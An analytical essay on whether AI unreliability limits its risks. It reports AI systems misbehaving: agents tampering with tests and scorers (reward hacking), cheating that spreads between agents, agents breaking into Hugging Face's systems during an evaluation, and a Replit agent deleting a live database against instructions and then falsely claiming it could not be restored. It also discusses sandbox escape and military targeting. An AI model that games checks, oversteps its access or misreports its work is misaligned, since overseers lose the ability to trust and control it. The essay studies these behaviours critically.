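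Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that agents at OpenAI were producing more than three days of research output for each day of human work. At the same time, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. But more output does not necessarily mean more progress. The Rundown AI notes that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. It also reports that OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August, but they had more computing power too, so the agents may account for only part of the increase. Help Net Security reports that agents seldom did the high-level planning.

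Kapoor and Narayanan expect unreliability to slow the use of AI longest in planning. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation called STABL and restated their position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. Their emphasis has changed since 2025. In the first essay they argued that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policy, whereas in the new one they say that adapting to it will require "dramatic institutional change". They also promise to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, and describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

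The best evidence for the chasm comes from their own group. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave leading AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both.

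The agents' records show where they went wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor or made-up data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. Their own automated reviews included many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with hours left and less than half of one budget spent.

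The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers, who had spent months on the same questions, knew that a machine had written the answers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge both problems, as well as their own reputation for doubting forecasts of explosive progress. A reader commented that poor use of time and money might come from the software around the model, which would be easier to fix than poor judgement.

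Even so, the study is some evidence of a gap in mid-2026, though there is less evidence that the gap is growing. AI has clearly advanced fast on checkable tasks, but two papers reviewed once can't show how fast it is advancing on open-ended research. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly.

### What could release the brake

The most familiar objection is that competition rewards companies for releasing products before they are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races to release are common in history and that regulation has ended many of them, for example in meatpacking, mining and steamboats. These races happen when a company can leave others to bear the consequences of its accidents. In self-driving cars, where blame is easy to assign, the cautious Waymo leads the market. Cruise lost its licence and then shut down, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

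"AI as Normal Technology" also gives social media as a counterexample. Social media companies raced to make their feeds more compelling, and regulators were slow to act, partly because researchers still can't agree on what harm the feeds have done. Chatbots for the general public look more like social media than like cars. The newsletter that grew out of the essay, which has the same title, admitted in 2025 that the popularity of AI companions had taken most observers by surprise. The essay leaves out military AI, where the pressure to deploy early may be strongest.

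Another objection is that the laboratories use their newest systems themselves before anyone outside has seen them. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks is no protection against what happens there. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that faster research does not by itself change the world, because someone still has to turn it into products that people adopt. They also expect automated research to run into bottlenecks, and cite Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If AI makes a share *f* of research *s* times as fast, then

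overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

If AI does half the work a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. This supports their view as long as agents can't choose research directions or judge results. But by the same formula, research goes about 9 times as fast if AI takes over 90% of the work, and about 50 times as fast if it takes over 99%. The remaining human tasks limit the overall speed, so automating the last few would speed up research greatly. Their answer also doesn't cover a misaligned system that escapes from a laboratory or sabotages work there, a danger they treat separately.

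The most fundamental objection is that errors will slow the use of AI less as they become rarer. Kapoor and supporters of a much faster forecast agreed in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) that rare errors would make AI unsuitable for settings that demand high assurance until at least 2029. For the longer term, the reply is that institutions would change slowly even if the technology were perfect, as they did with electricity, and that people would use the time to build other controls. These include limiting each system to the access it needs, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers like those that halt trading when markets crash.

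That reply is reasonable, but it relies on slow institutions and good engineering instead of on unreliability. Errors delay the use of AI, but the delay makes people safer only if they build the controls before they need them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now call society's resilience the most neglected defence, so they evidently don't think people are using the delay well.

A good record of reliability also does not show that a system has the right aims. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it pursues goals its users never intended. An institution that waits for reliability will reject unreliable systems, but it would accept a misaligned system that works well, and that system would be more able to carry out a long plan than the ones rejected.

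## Harm from unreliable AI in wide use

Most people who use AI don't wait for it to become reliable, though hospitals and airlines may. Anyone can ask a chatbot about a rash, a lease or an election, and nobody has to approve the system for that purpose first. A system can therefore do a lot of harm through wide use, even if it has no superhuman ability.

### Small errors, many uses

A rough estimate of the harm multiplies four quantities:

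expected harm = uses × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × cost of each

Suppose people ask chatbots a billion questions a day, 1% of the answers are wrong, and people act on 1% of the wrong answers without noticing. (The numbers are invented.)

1,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 100,000

Although the chatbots were right 99% of the time and nearly all their errors had no effect, people would then act on 100,000 wrong answers a day. Most of these answers would do only minor harm, such as a spoiled dinner or a missed train. If one in 10,000 led to a serious injury, ten people a day would be seriously injured.

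Leaving out one of the four quantities can greatly change the result. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) illustrates one definition of risk by multiplying a 1% chance of wrong medical advice by an average liability claim of $500,000, which gives $5,000 per consultation. That would be right only if every piece of wrong advice led to a claim. If one in a thousand did, the expected cost would be $5. Researchers can measure error rates fairly easily, but they rarely know how many errors go uncaught.

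The share of errors that users miss may well rise as systems improve. A hallucination reads as smoothly as a true statement, so readers can't spot it by its style. People also check less when a system is usually right. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, students were easiest to mislead after four good conversations. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch 95% of the errors. If developers cut the error rate to 1% but users relax and catch only half of the errors, 0.5% of answers are still wrong and unnoticed, the same as before.

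before: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

after: 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005

The system makes a tenth as many errors, but each use is just as risky as before. People would probably use it more, so the total harm would go up.

Institutions that use the same model can also all fail at once. Imagine 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance on any given day that its AI system fails badly. On average, ten hospitals have a failure each day. If the hospitals use different systems that fail independently, thirty would almost never fail on the same day, and patients could go elsewhere. If they all use the same model and any fault affects every hospital, there are no failures on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 hospitals fail on the other day. The average is the same, but the second arrangement is much more dangerous. One advantage of a shared model is that a company that finds the fault can fix it for every hospital at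 once.

### Courts, news and a deleted database

The best records of AI errors come from courts, because judges publish their decisions. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline, two lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer yes. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and sanctioned the lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

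Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has been collecting such cases since April 2025. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put his total at 2,334 in late November. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The latest figures may still rise as Charlotin finds more cases, and 2026 already accounts for about 60% of the total. He mainly credits better models for the decline and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. His view has some merit, since American courts alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year.

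But Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts only cases in which a court noticed the invented material, and the errors nobody catches are the ones that do the harm. A made-up case is about the easiest legal error to catch, because anyone can look it up. Hicks also warns of AI-written arguments that quietly hurt the client, which no database of fake citations would include. Most of the people in Charlotin's cases represented themselves, so they had no lawyer to check the work. Specialised tools that search real legal documents before they answer still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

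In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot's answer, Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline did not allow claims after the trip. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The conversation took place in November 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. The ruling still matters for language models because a company that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has a reason to prevent them.

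The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of AI answers about news. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, a figure that includes problems other than false statements. Serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or wrong attribution, affected 31% of the answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. At that rate, someone who asked one news question a day would get about six seriously inaccurate answers a month. Readers may not notice, since *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through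 to links.

The journalists rated these answers in June and July 2025, according to a toolkit from the BBC/EBU team. The assistants were already improving. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen to 37%, from 51% in a BBC study that February, according to ASIS International. More recently, British fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* says many of the answers were accurate and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the most sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures as current, or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied across the country. Someone who relied on such an answer might miss out on a benefit without ever learning why.

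People who consult a language model about a medical problem can reach the wrong answer even when the model alone would get it right. In February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford published a trial in *Nature Medicine* in which about 1,300 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems, then decided what was wrong and what to do. Tested alone, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used their usual methods at home. Those using the models often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion out of several. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking follow-up questions. But the harm depends on the error rate of the person and the model together, which tests of the model alone don't measure.

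An AI agent's mistake can do damage before anyone reads its output. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database against instructions. The database belonged to the investor Jason Lemkin and held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore it, but the damage was slight because a backup existed and he restored the data despite what the agent had said. Replit then announced that it would keep test databases separate from live ones.

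### Radiologists with and without AI

These cases don't show what would have happened without AI. Lawyers made mistakes before ChatGPT, and some people who ask a chatbot for medical or legal advice would otherwise have had none. A fair estimate of the harm has to subtract the errors that AI prevents.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening made that comparison properly. Gommers and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones.

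Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, though that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, radiologists with AI did 44% fewer readings because most scans no longer needed a second reading.

The program is an image classifier, not a language model, so the trial provides little evidence about fluent errors. But it shows that an imperfect system can reduce harm when a trained person checks its work and the two tend to miss different things. The developers could also test the program against a clear standard, because women's later diagnoses show whether its readings were right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump has no trained person checking the answer and no comparable testing to rely on.

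### Products that do not work

Some researchers think attention should go to such failures instead of to speculation about powerful AI. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue that critics of AI, like the people who sell it, often wrongly assume that the products work. They examined 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology failed and caused harm. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others were badly engineered or broke down under real conditions, and some companies had exaggerated what their products could do.

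In Michigan, a program called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sent someone else to take their English exam. The company classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the government began cancelling visas without first getting an expert opinion on the evidence. Experts later estimated error rates from 1% to 30%. If that range applies to the tests the company called invalid, it misclassified between about 340 and 10,000 of them.

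These cases are evidence against the idea that institutions wait until a system is reliable before adopting it. The agencies adopted unreliable systems, perhaps because the errors harmed other people rather than the agencies. Human review did not always help either. In Idaho, officials who heard appeals against an algorithm's cuts to disability benefits said they lacked the authority and expertise to question its results.

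Raji and colleagues call fears of losing control of AI extremely premature. They write that anyone who worries that AI will work too well has to assume that it works at all. This was a reasonable challenge in 2022, and the incidents they describe remain good evidence that bad products can do serious harm. But they are weak evidence about the limits of AI in general, because they mostly involve systems quite unlike today's leading models. AI has since proved famous conjectures and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems. Useless products, such as a fraud detector that doesn't work, can be sold in the same year that another company builds a system that is dangerously good at hacking.

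Their practical advice has held up better. They point out that existing law already lets regulators act against products that don't work. The US Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can pursue a company for misleading claims without proving intent to deceive or taking a view on superintelligence.

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, a March 2023 essay, Gary Marcus agreed with LeCun about what language models lacked and called them an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI. LeCun was reassured by their limited capability, but Marcus worried about what people would connect them to. He warned of "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable and widely deployed. In his view, power matters most, and it often comes down to access. A single idiot with the nuclear codes, he argued, could in principle destroy the world.

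Marcus's essay combines two dangers that unreliability affects in opposite ways. Much of it concerns criminals and terrorists, who would usually get less help from an error-prone assistant. Unreliability is itself dangerous only when the model has access to something important and nobody stops its mistakes. In 2023 Marcus thought many people could die, but he said in an interview carried by the Taipei Times (2023) that he was not personally that concerned about human extinction, "at least for now".

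### Weapons

Marcus sounded much more alarmed in February 2026, when the US Department of War was pressing Anthropic to remove restrictions on the military use of its models. He wrote in *Code Red for Humanity?* (2026) that putting unreliable generative AI in weapons without human oversight could be catastrophic.

The head of Anthropic gave a similar reason for refusing. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. He wrote that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, and that they would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He thought the weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, and said the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together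 on making them more reliable.

The department insisted on "any lawful use" and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. According to Fortune (2026), Undersecretary Emil Michael accused Amodei of wanting to control the US military personally. Who should make such decisions is a fair question, but it is separate from whether the models are reliable enough. The company that built them has little commercial reason to understate their quality.

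An unreliable autonomous weapon is dangerous even without a misaligned goal. It is also the most direct way for an ordinary error to cause a catastrophe, because a single mistaken strike between nuclear powers could start a war. Better reliability would reduce that danger, but an autonomous weapon that never missed would be very useful to a government that wanted to attack its own citizens.

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, M. L. Cummings calls for a ban until developers can predict hallucinations. She gives the example of a drone that confidently identifies a truck as a tank, which may not matter if the drone is taking pictures but matters a great deal if it is armed. Much of her evidence concerns GPT-4, which planned successfully in only about 12% of attempts in one study, and current models are far better. But even if models make fewer errors, developers would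 still have to predict the remaining ones to meet her condition. Predicting errors may be harder than reducing them, since Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents were no better at telling their successes from their failures on one of their two benchmarks.

Marcus relies on a different kind of evidence, a study in which language models played out nuclear crises and chose a nuclear option in 95% of cases. That result is alarming, but it suggests bad judgement more than unreliability, since a model that escalates nearly every time is consistent. It is also unclear how well a simulated crisis predicts what a model would recommend in a real one.

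Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can catch the errors. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that models too unreliable for autonomous weapons are also too unreliable to recommend targets, because people tend to approve what a machine suggests. The US military already uses language models to recommend targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude, through a Palantir system called Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury.

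One person checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, while fifty people sharing the work would have 72 minutes. If, to use invented rates, 1% of the targets were wrong and reviewers caught 90% of the errors, one wrong target would still get through on the first day. At that pace, the number of reviewers and their freedom to reject targets may matter as much as the quality of the model.

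### From many small harms to a catastrophe

Except in weapons systems, a single chatbot error is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but many small errors could conceivably add up to one. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two ways AI could destroy civilisation. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

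Kasirzadeh illustrates the second with a story set in 2040. Years of AI-driven propaganda, surveillance, hacking and job losses have left people distrustful and economies unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents, markets crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into wars that nobody can stop.

Unreliability plays a fairly small part in this story. The propaganda, the spying and the cyberattack all come from AI that does what its users want. Errors matter only after the blackout, when previously minor faults in AI systems spread through health care and communications. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* likewise expects the first harms to society as a whole to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere, though it concedes that the harms so far have not been catastrophic.

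For errors themselves to add up to a catastrophe, five things would have to happen:

1. AI systems make many errors that people don't catch.
2. The errors damage something that many people depend on, such as the courts or trust in news.
3. The damage builds up faster than people repair it.
4. Trouble in one institution spreads to others.
5. A shock then causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

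The first is very likely true already, though nobody knows the numbers. Evidence for the second is thin. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites a survey in which trust in news had fallen to 37%, its lowest level since 2015, while 10% of people used chatbots for news. The two trends may be connected, but most of the decline probably has other causes, since 90% of people didn't use chatbots for news. The EBU's deputy director general said that people who don't know what to trust end up trusting nothing. This may be true, but the EBU's journalists rated chatbots' answers and did not measure anyone's trust.

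Most of the evidence so far points against the third. Fake citations in court are becoming less common, news answers have improved, and Replit changed its product after one bad incident. But this evidence covers only errors that somebody noticed. AI could also be filling medical records and legal files with small mistakes that nobody notices.

Kasirzadeh expects failures to spread between AI systems when one system's wrong output becomes another's input, much as one failed power station can bring down others or a small trading error can set off a chain of automatic trades. This is plausible, especially as companies connect agents to one another, but her examples of actual cascades come from markets and power grids.

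Nothing yet supports the last step, to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread fast, but most of the disrupted economies recovered, which is evidence against permanent collapse. She accepts that her hypothesis still needs validation, and proposes computer simulations and better monitoring.

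Simulations would depend heavily on assumptions about how fast errors build up, but researchers could measure that rate directly. They could take a random sample of court filings or medical notes that nobody has complained about, check every statement against the original records, and repeat this each year. A rising share of undetected errors would be the first real evidence that they accumulate. If the share fell while AI use grew, that would cast doubt on the theory, at least as it applies to errors.

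## Whether AI failures are random or directed at a goal

The mistakes that chatbots make in court filings and medical notes aren't directed at any goal. The classical fear about advanced AI is instead that a system will competently pursue a goal its developers never intended. A merely erratic system might kill people, as a badly run chemical plant might, but it would not resist being shut down.

Whether failures are random or directed at a goal affects which precautions work. Suppose three computers each give a wrong reading 1% of the time, independently, and a controller goes with the majority. Two or more will be wrong at the same time only about 0.03% of the time.

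3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

A vote among three systems will rarely catch the error if all three run a model that aims at the wrong thing, because they will usually agree. A system with a goal may also try another route when something blocks it, which a random fault does not do.

### Bias and scatter

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines which kind of failure to expect as models improve. The researchers put the same question to a model many times and used a standard statistical method to split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, so it is large when the model makes the same mistake each time. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average.

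error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

An error-incoherence of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and 1 means its failures are entirely random. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that answers 90 every time has an error-incoherence of 0, while one whose answers vary randomly but average 100 has an error-incoherence of 1.

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
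|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 every time | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 half the time, 110 half the time | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 half the time, 120 half the time | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

Multiple-choice answers have no numerical average, so there the researchers used the probabilities that a model gave to each option. They measured the gaps with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *y* puts all the probability on the right answer, *f* is what the model gives on one run, and *f̄* is its average over many runs (calculated on logarithms), then

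bias² = *D*(*y* ‖ *f̄*) and variance = average of *D*(*f̄* ‖ *f*)

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, usually running each question at least 30 times. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions designed to reveal worrying tendencies, such as self-preservation.

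The clearest result is that on all these tasks, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from scatter. Hard questions also call for more reasoning, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were noticeably more incoherent but about as accurate.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were equally or slightly more incoherent, and that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the models learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

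Averaging several answers reduced the scatter in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. This method works for exam questions, but an agent can't use it to correct a payment it has already sent.

Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause occasional industrial accidents, and think it is less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. Their accompanying blog post gave the example of an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The blogger RobertM (2026) quotes this passage in a critical reply, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*.

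### Whether exam mistakes reveal goals

RobertM's main complaint is that "incoherence" suggests a muddled mind, while the paper measures only the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has 2 and 8. Error-incoherence doubles from 40% to 80%, even though the larger model makes a tenth of the error and its answers vary less. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent because its answers don't vary.

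RobertM also thinks that most of the experiments show coherence staying the same or improving as models get larger. One of the researchers replied that the word "incoherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout.

A deeper problem is that a mistake in an exam may have nothing to do with goals. A child who always forgets to carry the one makes a consistent error without wanting the sum to be wrong. RobertM makes this point about the models that imitated the step-by-step program. The small ones had a large bias because they lacked the skill, which says little about what a highly skilled system would try to do. A system with a hidden aim might answer every science question correctly, since it would gain nothing by getting them wrong. (This is one reason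 researchers deliberately train models with hidden flaws.)

The finding about length is more solid, though its cause is uncertain. Long reasoning may make models erratic, or some wrong answers may take a longer argument to justify, so that long attempts by any model end in a wider variety of answers. Either way, the finding fits the fact that the chance of an error grows with the number of steps in a task. It is some evidence that the models of 2025 would have bungled a long secret plan, but weaker evidence about current models, which can complete much longer tasks.

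A model can be biased because it misses the goal it was trained on, or because its training rewarded something other than what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no meaningful problem of the second kind, so their study offers no reassurance about badly specified training goals. This is the study's most important limit, and they acknowledge it. They worry that with such goals, the second kind of bias would come to dominate as models become more capable and other errors disappear, and they want more research on it.

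### How reward hacking works

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. It happens because the score in reinforcement learning is only a proxy for what developers want. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers have to design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. For instance, a model that has to make a program pass its tests can repair the program or tamper with the tests. Either approach earns full marks, so training makes the model more likely to repeat whichever one it used.

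Cheating can win even if a model seldom tries it. Suppose a model attempts an honest repair nine times in ten and succeeds in 5% of those attempts, while its occasional cheats succeed 90% of the time. (The rates are invented.)

honest passes: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045

cheating passes: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

Two thirds of the rewarded attempts are cheats, so training pushes the model towards cheating. If honest repairs worked 80% of the time, cheats would make up only a ninth of the rewarded attempts. A model is therefore most likely to learn to cheat from hard tasks.

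Task difficulty also seems to matter after training. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function used in the scoring. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. In 72% of the cheating episodes, the models' written reasoning explicitly justified the shortcut, often as legitimate problem-solving, which accidental errors don't usually come with.

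### How often models cheat

The security startup Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

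The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, but InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that two closed models cheated even more. The table combines the article's figures with those on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

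| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | InternetUA |

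None of these models cheats every time, but when they do, the cheating nearly always serves to make their work look successful. Random slips would spoil the work at least as often as they made it look successful. In this sense, even GPT-6.2 Astra's rare cheats are directed at a goal. The rates don't reliably predict how often agents cheat in everyday work, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios to find out whether agents would cheat, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

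The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every model it checked, though nobody had prompted the models to cheat. It counted any action that went outside a task's scope or broke an explicit rule as cheating. Each model made 475 runs at hacking tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. The true rates could be higher because the institute's automated monitor may have missed some cases. Most models did not admit to cheating when asked afterwards.

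Cheating can also spread between agents, which independent errors don't do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

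The cheating carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem with no record of other agents' work, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that relied on several agents to check one another would get much less safety than the calculation with three independent computers suggests.

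### Two readings of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers. OpenAI's first explanation was that the models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

Investigators from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research later corrected this account of the motive. They found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems in the intended way. The agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept those answers as legitimate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds OpenAI's finding that its agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time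 and a task that might be impossible. The test's writers had suspected that a few of its problems had no solution, and the models had come to the same conclusion.

About 700 agents took part. A hot mess would not have kept so many of them working towards the same end.

Yann LeCun, who thinks current AI is too limited to threaten humanity, told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and called the incidents totally preventable. He is right that the confinement failed. OpenAI's monitoring was also so poor that the company learned of the break-in only about a week later. Thaman's results give LeCun's view some further support, because simple changes to the test environments removed 88% of the cheating without making the models less successful.

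It is harder to judge whether the agents did exactly what OpenAI asked, because OpenAI has not published their instructions. The company says the behaviour was unintended. If the agents were told to solve the problems, they were not asked to deceive the scorer. LeCun's description fits better if "what they've been asked to do" means getting a high score by any available method.

But LeCun's description is close to the classical fear. In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Geoffrey Hinton says of AI systems that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". He worries that they may derive subgoals that make people an obstacle, even if nobody means any harm. Hinton and LeCun agree that the agents were pursuing their goal. LeCun finds this reassuring because engineers can build better barriers. Hinton considers it the danger, because people would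 have to foresee every harmful way of reaching the goal.

How long containment would hold depends on how capable the agents become. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. This seems likely, since an agent that is good at finding flaws in software can also find them in the software that confines it. Better controls would still help by giving people more time to notice an escape attempt.

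### Unreliable ability and unreliable obedience

Much of the debate treats "unreliable" as a single quality. An AI system has unreliable ability if it tries to do what people asked and sometimes fails. It has unreliable obedience if it sometimes tries to do something else, whether or not it could have done what they asked. A nurse who miscounts tablets has unreliable ability, and more training in arithmetic would help. The same training would not help a nurse who falsifies the record to finish early, because that nurse's obedience is unreliable.

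The security company Dreadnode tested whether models would obey an instruction not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports results for 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. Without such an instruction, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. Under the strictest instruction, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the warnings. Misunderstanding can hardly explain all the cheating that remained, because the rule was so plain.

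Ability and obedience don't always improve together. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's test, but it guessed at 59% of the factual questions it failed to answer correctly from memory. In AISI's tests, the three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs. With 475 runs each, most of that spread could be chance, so the results don't clearly show that cheating declined in OpenAI's newer models.

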